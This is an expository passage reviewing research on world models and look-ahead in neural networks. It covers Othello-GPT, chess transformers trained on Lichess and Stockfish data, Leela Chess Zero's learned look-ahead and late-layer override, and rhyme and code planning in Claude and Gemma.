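Othello-GPT is a transformer, and Mamba and the RNN are other designs for processing sequences. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks have only a weak tendency to use the board. I would describe Mamba and the RNN differently, because their same-board scores rose a great deal.

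Othello training lowered the score for telling different boards apart in all five designs the researchers tested, as would happen if the networks merged them. The networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. The researchers also trained a network to write out the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board had the same legal moves as the real one.

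This doesn't contradict the probes that read over 99% of squares correctly from Othello-GPT. A network can contain information that it doesn't rely on when it learns something new from a few examples. Planning to win would be a new task of this kind, since it depends on facts that don't affect which moves are legal, such as who has more discs.

A network can group positions by their legal moves and still tell them apart. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns, but that these are distinct enough to identify each intersection. Because of this grouping, when the network mistakes one intersection for a similar one, its next turn is usually still legal. This would help less with planning, because a legal turn chosen for the wrong intersection can lead away from the destination.

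### Whether local rules can add up to a model

One can accept all the evidence that Othello-GPT uses local rules and still hold that it has a model of the game. Othello's rule for legal moves breaks down into local patterns, each made up of an empty square, a line of one to six opposing discs, and one's own disc at the end. There are exactly 960 of these patterns for the 60 playable squares. A network with a correct detector for each would find every legal move on every possible board. Craik required only that a model share the relation-structure of what it models, and these detectors would together meet that standard for legality. The A4 rule is a weaker case because it ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, which makes it only approximately right.

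There is also a theoretical argument that the mechanism's form matters less than what it can do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices, so it applies equally to an agent made of a million local rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents. But nobody can give Othello-GPT a goal, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether it has such a model.

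Chawla and colleagues provide more direct evidence of shared structure. They trained single networks on two games at once, for example ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's record of the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. They also trained a network on Othello and a copy of it with scrambled names for the squares. The records of the two boards had a similarity of only 0.03, but this rose to 0.98 after a rotation, compared with 0.68 for random patterns. So the record of the board does not depend on the particular tokens, but many local rules could still be filling it in.

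*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* suggests that humans also mix abstract models with heuristics. It guesses that our limited memory and speed force us to abstract more, while a large network can store an enormous number of specific rules. On this view, the difference matters in practice when neither has learned a specific rule for a situation. The essay's example is Othello on a 10×10 board, which a person could play straight away.

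Since Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, a fairer test would keep the 8×8 board and withhold a pattern. One could train a new network only on games in which, for example, a line of five opposing discs never appears along the top edge but does appear along the other three. If the network handled such a line correctly the first time it appeared on the top edge, it would have to be applying something more general than a rule for each place. If it failed only there, that would favour separate rules. Li and colleagues' control, which left out every game that opened with C5, can't settle this question because the remaining games still contained all the local patterns.

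A more informative experiment for planning would be to change one disc in the network's record of the board, add several more moves to the list, and check whether each later board follows from the changed one. If it did, the network would have an update rule that works on boards, including boards that never occurred. If the disc went back to its old colour at the next move, the network could only work out the board from a list of moves, and a planner built on it would have to extend that list for every continuation it searched.

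## Can a network that predicts players' moves play better than those players?

To test whether language models only repeat strategies from their training data, researchers need games between people who were trying to win, and chess has far more of these than Othello. The website Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings, so researchers can compare a network's playing strength with that of the people whose moves it learned to predict.

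An Elo rating measures playing strength from game results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Lichess uses a refinement of Elo called Glicko-2. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, and networks are often rated against chess programs, while people are mostly rated against other people.

Karvonen trained two networks to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks received no rules, board positions or player ratings. The smaller one had eight layers and 25 million parameters, about the same as Othello-GPT, and the larger one had twice as many of each. Over 99% of their moves were legal. The smaller network scored 46% and the larger one 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, a search program, which has a rating of about 1300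 at that level.

A score of 64% against a 1300 player suggests a rating of about 1400. The average rating in the training games was 1690, which Karvonen regards as above the networks' level. So the networks had learned to play chess, but not better than the people they learned from. They also weren't replaying games from memory. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 of their games, and by the tenth turn each had departed from every training game.

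The networks also represented the board. A linear probe on the larger one identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% on an untrained copy. Karvonen then erased from this representation the piece that the network was about to move. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 41% to 92%. According to Karvonen, similar attempts on the Othello network trained on championship games had given poor results, perhaps because it had so few games to learn from.

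### How strong are these players?

A network can predict people's moves more accurately if it estimates how good the players are, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. Karvonen trained a probe to classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one, even though the network's input never included ratings.

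To test whether this estimate affects play, he averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding the difference to the activations should make the network predict stronger players, and subtracting it should make it predict weaker ones. The table gives the networks' scores against the weakest level of Stockfish, over 5,000 games for each entry:

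| Network and start of game | Unchanged | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

More than 98% of moves remained legal after the edits, so illegal moves can't explain how badly the networks played when the skill estimate was lowered.

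In games with random openings, the larger network's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and raising its skill estimate recovered half of the loss. When Karvonen applied the skill probe to 4,000 of these games, it classified 99.4% of them as games by weak players. This makes sense for a network that predicts people, because anyone who opens with random-looking moves will probably go on to play badly. The network therefore scored low partly because it was predicting weak players, and it could play much better from the same positions. The other half of the loss may be due to the positions being unfamiliar.

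One participant in the Hacker News thread had claimed that a prompt announcing total victory for a "genius grandmaster" would get a sufficiently capable model to produce new winning strategies. Karvonen's results make part of this plausible, because they show that earlier moves can lead a network to play below its ability and that changing its estimate of the players can improve its play again. But he edited activations rather than trying a prompt, and the larger network gained less than three points from the normal starting position. Nothing in the results suggests that it found strategies better than those in its training games.

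### Outplaying the people in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested directly whether a network can become stronger than every player it learned from. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on Lichess games, again one character at a time, but used only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network trained on players below 1500 did not exceed that limit.

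The two successes depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a program picks a move from the network's probabilities. The usual rule raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

At *T* = 1 nothing changes. As *T* approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most probable move. Recall the position in noughts and crosses where X has to block, and the network that had learned to predict people who block 60% of the time. At *T* = 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.6² = 0.36, 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.2² = 0.04. They add up to 0.44, and dividing by this gives about 82%, 9% and 9%:

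| Temperature | Block | Each losing move | Chance of losing to an opponent who never misses a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 9% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 1% | 2% |

The network has learned nothing new between the first row and the last. It still predicts its players perfectly, so training does not penalize it. The program has just stopped copying the players' mistakes at the rate they make them.

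Lowering the temperature favours the most probable move, so it helps only where that move is good, and it can make play worse where that move is a mistake. Suppose the good move has a probability of 20%, a tempting mistake has 60% and another mistake has 20%. At *T* = 0.5, the good move drops to about 9% and the tempting mistake rises to about 82%.

With several players, what matters is whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two players each find the good move 40% of the time. In one case, they choose different bad moves the other 60% of the time. In the other, they choose the same one. A network trained equally on both players would play the good move this often:

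| The players' mistakes | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | Always the most probable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 40% | 47% | 100% |
| The same | 40% | 31% | 0% |

When the two players make different mistakes, each bad move has an average probability of only 30%, so the good move is the most probable even though both players usually miss it. A majority vote has the same effect. When the players make the same mistake, that move has a probability of 60%, and a network that always chooses the most probable move plays worse than either player.

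Zhang and colleagues also prove that a perfect predictor cannot do this at *T* = 1, provided that each player is equally likely to have made any move in the data. Its policy is then the average of the *k* players' policies, so its average result *R* is the average of theirs:

*R*(network) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *R*(playerᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ *R*(playerᵢ)

An average can't be greater than its largest member, so the network can't beat the best player.

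Zhang and colleagues compared the moves that the network limited to 1000 made at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have made at 1. At the lower temperature, the share that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. These results fit the explanation that weak players often choose reasonable moves but occasionally make a mistake that costs them the game.

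Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because players limited to 1500 differ too little from one another. They found that, in positions that occurred often in the data, people's moves varied most with the limit at 1000 and least with the limit at 1500. This supports their explanation, though the comparison covers mainly openings and endgames, because most middle-game positions occur only once. Alternatively, a network of this size may not be able to play much better than 1500 after this amount of training. Training a larger network on the same games would help to decide between the two explanations.

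The majority vote isn't literal, because most middle-game positions occur only once and a new position has no recorded moves to count. The network has to estimate what its players would do there from what they did elsewhere, and the most probable move has to be a good one often enough. So the network generalizes to new positions even when it only predicts what ordinary players would do.

### Learning from a search program

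Training data can also come from a chess engine. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had the engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken over 24 years to compute one after another. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict the estimate for a given position and move.

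To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It doesn't generate the opponent's replies or any later positions. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, of which only 1.33% started from positions in the training data.

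Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs are better than people at exploiting its occasional blunders, and that the two pools of players may not be comparable. The gap of almost 600 points between the network's two ratings is also a reason for caution about *Transcendence*, which compares networks that played Stockfish with people who mostly played one another. The effect of temperature doesn't depend on that comparison, because it appears when the same network plays the same opponents.

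The network could not always finish a game it was winning. In one position it could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and both counted as near-certain wins. Because it did not receive its previous moves as input, it could keep switching between ways of winning without making progress. The researchers added a rule: if the best five moves all looked like near-certain wins and the search program Stockfish also rated them that way, the program used Stockfish's choice. The ratings therefore include a little help from search in games the network was already winning.

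A network can play this well without search by learning from values that minimax search has already computed. In the noughts and crosses position, minimax's values correspond to winning chances of 50% for the block and 0% for the other two moves, counting a draw as half a win. A network trained on many such values could learn that a move scores 0% if it leaves two noughts beside an empty square. It could then choose the block without generating O's reply.

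"Amortized planning" means that the search takes place in advance and the network learns its results. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) likewise describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The network's strength is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that it computes future positions when it plays. The researchers also compared smaller networks that had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The network with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, the one with four solved 40.5%, and the one with eight solved 79.5%, so the effect of depth isn't straightforward. More layers allow more successive steps of computation, which might follow a sequence of moves or might just recognize more complicated patterns. To find out whether a network looks ahead, researchers have to examine its activations, as some have done with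 Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself.

Search still makes a strong network play much better. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela's policy had an Elo rating of 2292 when it chose moves without search, while Leela with a search of 400 simulations per move reached 2858.

### Boards that the training data left out

A policy can contain the results of search and still fail in positions unlike those the search covered. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained another network with 270 million parameters to predict the move that Stockfish rated best. It receives the board directly, as a string of characters. They removed from the training data certain kinds of position that players can reach only by promoting pawns, such as boards with three white queens, and later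 tested the network on them. They also tested it on the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matched Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of board | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
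| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with many knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network learned rules that hold well beyond its training data. On the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its king to capture. It made legal moves in the other 338 positions with pinned pieces.

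The network's ability to choose good moves declined more, though the last column exaggerates the drop. Puzzles usually have only one good move, but a starting position has several, so a network can choose a different move from Stockfish's there without making a mistake. On a board with 15 white knights, many moves probably win.

Complete games are a better test. Mészáros and colleagues had the network play tournaments against five weak levels of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. Against the people and programs on Lichess, however, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers attribute this to human opponents also relying on memorized openings, and so playing worse in Chess960, while a search program chooses its moves the same way in both games. The earlier study by Ruoss and colleagues fits this explanation, since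 the rating of their smallest network dropped from 2054 to 1539 when it played Chess960 against other programs.

A variant called Horde changes the goal as well as the starting position. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything. The network won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, and came last in its tournament. Its wins as Black show that some of what it had learned was still useful, since capturing pieces is usually a good idea in standard chess too. But its training games all had the same goal, and its input can't specify another. With minimax, one would only need to change how it scores finished games, and the same search would find moves for the new goal.

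### What would make a strategy new?

The network trained on players who block 60% of the time supports only part of thomastjeffery's claim that a language model can only choose a winning strategy if its training data recorded that choice. The block was the most common move in the data, so the network did not discover it. But none of the players blocked every time, and a program that always picks the network's most probable move does. If a strategy is a rule for what to do in every position, the program follows one that none of the players followed, and it is better than theirs. *Transcendence* shows that the same can happen over whole games of chess.

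A network can also benefit when people know different things, which Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). Suppose one chess writer is right about 90% of openings and 50% of endgames, and another has the opposite strengths, so each averages 70% across the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the material on their stronger subject, a network that copies the mixture will be right 82% of the time on each subject (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). Its average is higher than either writer's, even at a temperature of 1. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumed that every player contributes equally in every position.

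Combining what different people know comes closer to inventing something. Abreu and colleagues trained a language model on statements about a fictional world by simulated experts, each of whom knew only part of it. They then asked it questions that no expert could answer alone, because each needed two facts known to different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple statistical shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60% right. The correct answers were new in that no source had them, although every fact they needed was in the data. The experiment involved no games, so it doesn't show that a chess network combines tactics from different players in this way.

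None of these experiments shows that a network trained to imitate players discovered an idea that none of those players could have found. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a network can devise solutions a human expert could not. Abreu and colleagues call such discoveries "skill discovery" and leave them outside their framework. Ruoss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to produce a network much stronger than the version of Stockfish it learned from.

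Leela Chess Zero learned from games against itself, not from human games. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, it used its network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with no further search, and reached an Elo rating of 2418, ahead of their own network's 2299. So a network can learn strong strategies that people did not supply. But Leela's training favoured moves that helped it win, whereas a language model trained on people's games only has to predict their moves.

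## Can a network look ahead without a search program?

The network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero is a transformer, like Othello-GPT, but it is not a language model. It receives chess positions, not text or a written record of the moves, and gives a probability for each legal move. For each position in its training games, a search program guided by an earlier network explored possible continuations, and the new network learned to predict what share of the search went to each move. Experiments on Leela can therefore show what a transformer can compute in a single pass, but not that a network trained on text computes anything similar.

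A version of this network that chose its moves without search reached a rating of over 2600 on Lichess. Like the policies that Ruoss and colleagues trained on an engine's evaluations, it could in principle play this well by recognizing patterns. A knight that attacks a king and a queen at once forms a distinctive pattern on the board, and a network could favour moves that produce this pattern without computing what happens next.

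### The square of a move that nobody has made

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of future moves in Leela's activations. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and scores a move using the activations for the squares the piece leaves and lands on. They guessed that Leela would also represent later moves in the activations for the squares those moves involve.

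They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They count each player's move separately, so the third move is the solver's second. To find puzzles where pattern recognition was unlikely to be enough, they kept only those that met three conditions:

- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
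- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious.

This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4.

For each puzzle, the researchers made an altered version by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They picked a change that stopped the winning move from working but had little effect on the weak network's output. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered version. If the probability Leela gave the winning move fell sharply, its choice depended on information in that square's activations at that layer.

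In the example, the alteration was on h6. Replacing the activations there had the largest effect in the early layers, where little else differs between the two versions. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, which the rook reaches only on the third move. In the late layers, it was g6, where the knight lands.

The same pattern held on average. The researchers measured the effect in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10 (numbering the 15 layers from 0 to 14), replacing the activations on the third move's square lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Replacing those on the most sensitive square in each puzzle, other than the altered square and the first move's square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

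The second test concerned how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In 29.8% of puzzles, this link was the strongest of the head's 4,096 links. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a move from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 links to zero had a much smaller effect. Even in a minority of puzzles, an effect this large is remarkable for a single number among about 1.5 million in the network's attention heads.

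Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could pass on information about what it would attack from there. When the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's square in the heads for the matching piece, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. These results are hard to explain if the network only recognizes patterns in the current position.

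Finally, they trained probes to predict where the third move would land, given the square of the first. The best probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. The high score partly reflects the choice of puzzles, since a probe couldn't predict the third move nearly as well if the opponent had several good replies.

Together these tests are good evidence that Leela looks ahead, in the sense that it computes information about a later move and this information affects its present one. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of their selected puzzles, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of puzzles before selection. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles, where the special link in layer 12 mattered less than the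 head's other links combined.

### Longer lines and second choices

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela considers more than one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their tests to later moves and to positions with two good options.

Probes could still find the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth, but their accuracy fell with each step. For the seventh move it was low, though higher than for a network with random weights. The fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles where the opponent answered each of the solver's first two moves by moving to the square where the solver's piece had just landed. The effect was barely visible in puzzles where the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to.

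The head in layer 12 also seems to carry information back from the fifth move. It responds to similar arrangements of squares whether they arise on moves one to three or on moves three to five, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. The mechanism is not fully general, though, because this head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't.

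For the second question, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves, A and B, a probability of about one half each. Replacing the activations on the square of the third move in the line starting with B often raised the probability of A. Part of this increase occurs because probabilities add up to 1, so lowering B's probability raises the total for the other moves. The result still shows that later moves in line B affect how Leela rates B's first move, even when A is an equally strong candidate.

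That is close to planning. If a policy's score for each move reflects how well the line that follows turns out, then picking the highest-scoring move means choosing by expected results, without a separate step to compare lines. But the scores may instead depend on learned patterns of squares that usually go with good results. Cruz says that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

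### Solved in the middle, missed at the end

Even if Leela looks ahead, other computations may decide which move it plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied this by reading a policy from every layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part of the network that normally produces the move probabilities. They then let the policies play one another, always choosing the most probable move:

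| Policy read from | Elo in the tournament |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Final output | 2268 |

The later layers don't just become more confident in a choice that earlier layers have made. In one puzzle that the network solves, Black wins by sacrificing a knight with check on g3. The table follows that move and two attractive mistakes:

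| Policy read from | Knight to g3 (wins) | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| Layer 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| Layer 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| Layer 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| Final output | 88% | under 1% | under 1% |

The winning sacrifice already ranks first at layer 6, by a narrow margin. At layer 9 it ranks below a check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it ranks below a rook move that prepares an attack. It returns to first place at layer 13 and leads by a wide margin in the final output.

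In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first at a middle layer but not in the final output. To find them, they reused the filters of Jenner and colleagues but kept puzzles that some earlier layer solved and the final output did not. They also required that Leela give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% after the correct first move. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that met the original criteria and that Leela solved.

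In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network's final output is instead a quiet move, one that is neither a check nor a capture. 45.6% of the puzzles end in checkmate, and in about half of those the mate comes on the solver's second move.

The researchers repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the middle layers had solved them by luck. Those layers favour aggressive moves, and most of the solutions are checks or captures, so a policy that favours checks could sometimes pick a winning one without computing anything about the future. All three tests gave similar patterns to before, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles.

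They also tested whether the middle layers' solutions depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 forgotten puzzles, the third move's square had an unusually large effect and the correct move was still the favourite just before the last layer. Cutting the special link in layer 12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting all the head's other links did so in 9.8%. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Information about the third move can reach the first by other routes, so these cuts may understate how often the solution depended on look-ahead. The results are direct evidence that look-ahead put the correct move in first place in a large minority of the 2,068 puzzles, though luck remains possible in the others.

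The value output estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. Sandmann and colleagues made the correct move and the network's own choice on separate boards, and ran the network again on each. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output gave the solver a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the network's choice. This shows only that the network can recognize the better position once it is on the board, because the comparison takes two further passes, each run after a move has been made. In the original position, the value output gives the solver on average only a 21.6% chance of winning, and a draw is the most likely result. After the correct move, the chance of winning rises to 75.6%. The evidence that a single pass computes the solution comes from the middle layers.

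### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe moves, which is a sensible habit in most positions and a bad one in puzzles about sacrifices. To measure this, they used the formulas with which an old version of Stockfish scored features such as the safety of a king or threats against pieces. For a feature *c* and the policy π read from a layer, they computed

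Δ*c* = Σₘ π(*m*) × [*c*(after move *m*) − *c*(now)]

which is the average change in the feature if one picks moves according to that policy. If a policy gives 70% to a move that adds 20 points of king safety and 30% to one that takes away 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Over 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers moved towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

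The researchers then tried to weaken the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They found the direction in the activations that most increases this preference and shifted the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. They calculated the direction from ordinary games and chose the strength of the shift using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. At that strength, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that weren't in the general set. Shifting the activations in random directions helped far less.

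On the general set, the share of solved puzzles rose from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had missed before, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. With the shift, it solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this set and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the shift does more than restore answers that the network had already computed. Bolder play helps on puzzles in general, which probably accounts for some of the 71.7%.

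Two further results support the idea of an override. First, 63.4% of forgotten puzzles are still solved after the last attention step, so the correct move is usually displaced in the one step that remains. Second, when the researchers made a similar shift as early as layer 2, about three quarters of the improvement in the recovered puzzles appeared only in the final layer. The early shift apparently left the middle layers' computation mostly unchanged and weakened the override at the end.

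The network that predicted 60% blockers in noughts and crosses lost games because training rewarded it for reproducing its players' mistakes. Leela's errors on the forgotten puzzles seem to have a different cause. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. Had these positions come up in training, Leela would have learned to play the correct move. The override seems to work well on the positions in the training games and to carry over to rare ones where it fails.

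The last layer is useful most of the time. On the puzzles that Leela solves, the policy read just before that layer picks the correct first move in only 76.7% of cases. In the tournament, this earlier policy was rated about 600 points below the final output.

Search repairs most of the damage. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the complete program played the correct first move, depending on how many positions it could examine. The right-hand column replaces the final policy with the one read just before the last layer:

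| Positions examined | Final policy | Policy before the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

After searching only eight positions, the program finds more than half of the solutions that its network missed. It examines the position after the correct move, where the value output is usually accurate, and the favourable estimate leads it to search that move further.

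These results make it risky to infer what a network can compute from the move it plays. Someone who tested only Leela's output would conclude that it can't solve these puzzles, although its look-ahead mechanism alone would lead us to expect that it could. The causal tests cover a single network, but the same loss of solutions appeared in every other Leela network examined. The researchers also cite studies in which language models' late layers override correct answers, but it is unknown whether late layers also override solutions that a language model has computed step by step.

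### Sokoban

Leela learned from a search program, but networks have also learned to plan without one. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied networks that play Sokoban, and Sandmann and colleagues cite both studies as finding learned planning that affects what the network does. Bush and colleagues' agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error without being given a model of the game to search. Taufeeque and colleagues examined a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step to the next, so it can develop a plan over several steps rather than in a single pass. Sokoban has no opponent, however, so nobody can disrupt a working plan once the player has found it.

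### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model that writes a poem has a similar problem, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the earlier words have to lead up to it. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, describe the experiment and repeat it on another model.

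The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies its first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose a rhyme first and then pick the other words to fit.

Lindsey and colleagues found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. Without intervention, Claude ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "a powerful habit". When they substituted a representation of "green", Claude ended the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme with the first line.

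In the suppression test, the words before the rhyme also changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", so Claude's choice of those words depended on the rhyme word that would follow. If "rabbit" had been active only as one of many words associated with carrots, suppressing it should not have changed the start of the phrase.

Nainani and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general test. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into thousands of separate features. By their definition, a model is planning for a later word if one of its features meets two conditions:

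1. The feature promotes the later word, meaning that the word is among those whose probability it raises most.
2. Suppressing the feature at an earlier point changes the next word, changes at least one of the words in between, and removes the later word from the text.

If a feature promotes the word but has an effect only immediately before the word appears, they call it improvisation. They count a case as undecided if the word was already in the prompt or if suppression makes the model produce nonsense. (Strictly, all this applies to tokens, which can be parts of words or single symbols.)

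The researchers gave the rhyming prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and it wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but they found no features that met both conditions. Some of the features behind "habit" responded to sounds, and others to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last moment. So a line that rhymes is not evidence that a model chose the rhyme in advance.

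This negative result is weaker than the positive one for Claude. The features examined accounted for at least 60% of the model's prediction, so the rest could involve planning. The test could also miss a plan that isn't tied to a particular word, such as a plan to end with some kind of animal.

### Planning and improvising in code

The same small model did plan in some programming tasks, at least by this definition. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma could solve. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python, so the correct code tells the sorting function to use that index. A feature that promoted "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma,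 and the program sorted the pairs incorrectly.

Another task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The model normally used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. A feature that promoted the "2" in the last bracket was active before the model began writing the formula. Without this feature, the model instead wrote a program that adds 1 to each number to get the next. This is wrong, since the first few tetrahedral numbers are 1, 4, 10 and 20.

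These plans are small. In the first example, the model chose a comma because a digit would follow a few tokens later. In the second, the feature for "2" might also carry information about the whole formula, so suppressing it could disrupt more than a plan to write one digit. Still, in both examples the model chose a token because of what it would write later.

Gemma switched between planning and improvisation on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next in the same program. The base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, could solve the tasks that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. It did plan, though less effectively, so the later training seems to have improved an ability that was already there.

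### What an opponent adds

Nainani and colleagues use "planning" for something closer to look-ahead than to comparing the results of possible actions. The experiment with Claude comes somewhat nearer to such a comparison, because two candidate words were active at once, but it doesn't show that Claude worked out both lines and picked the better one.

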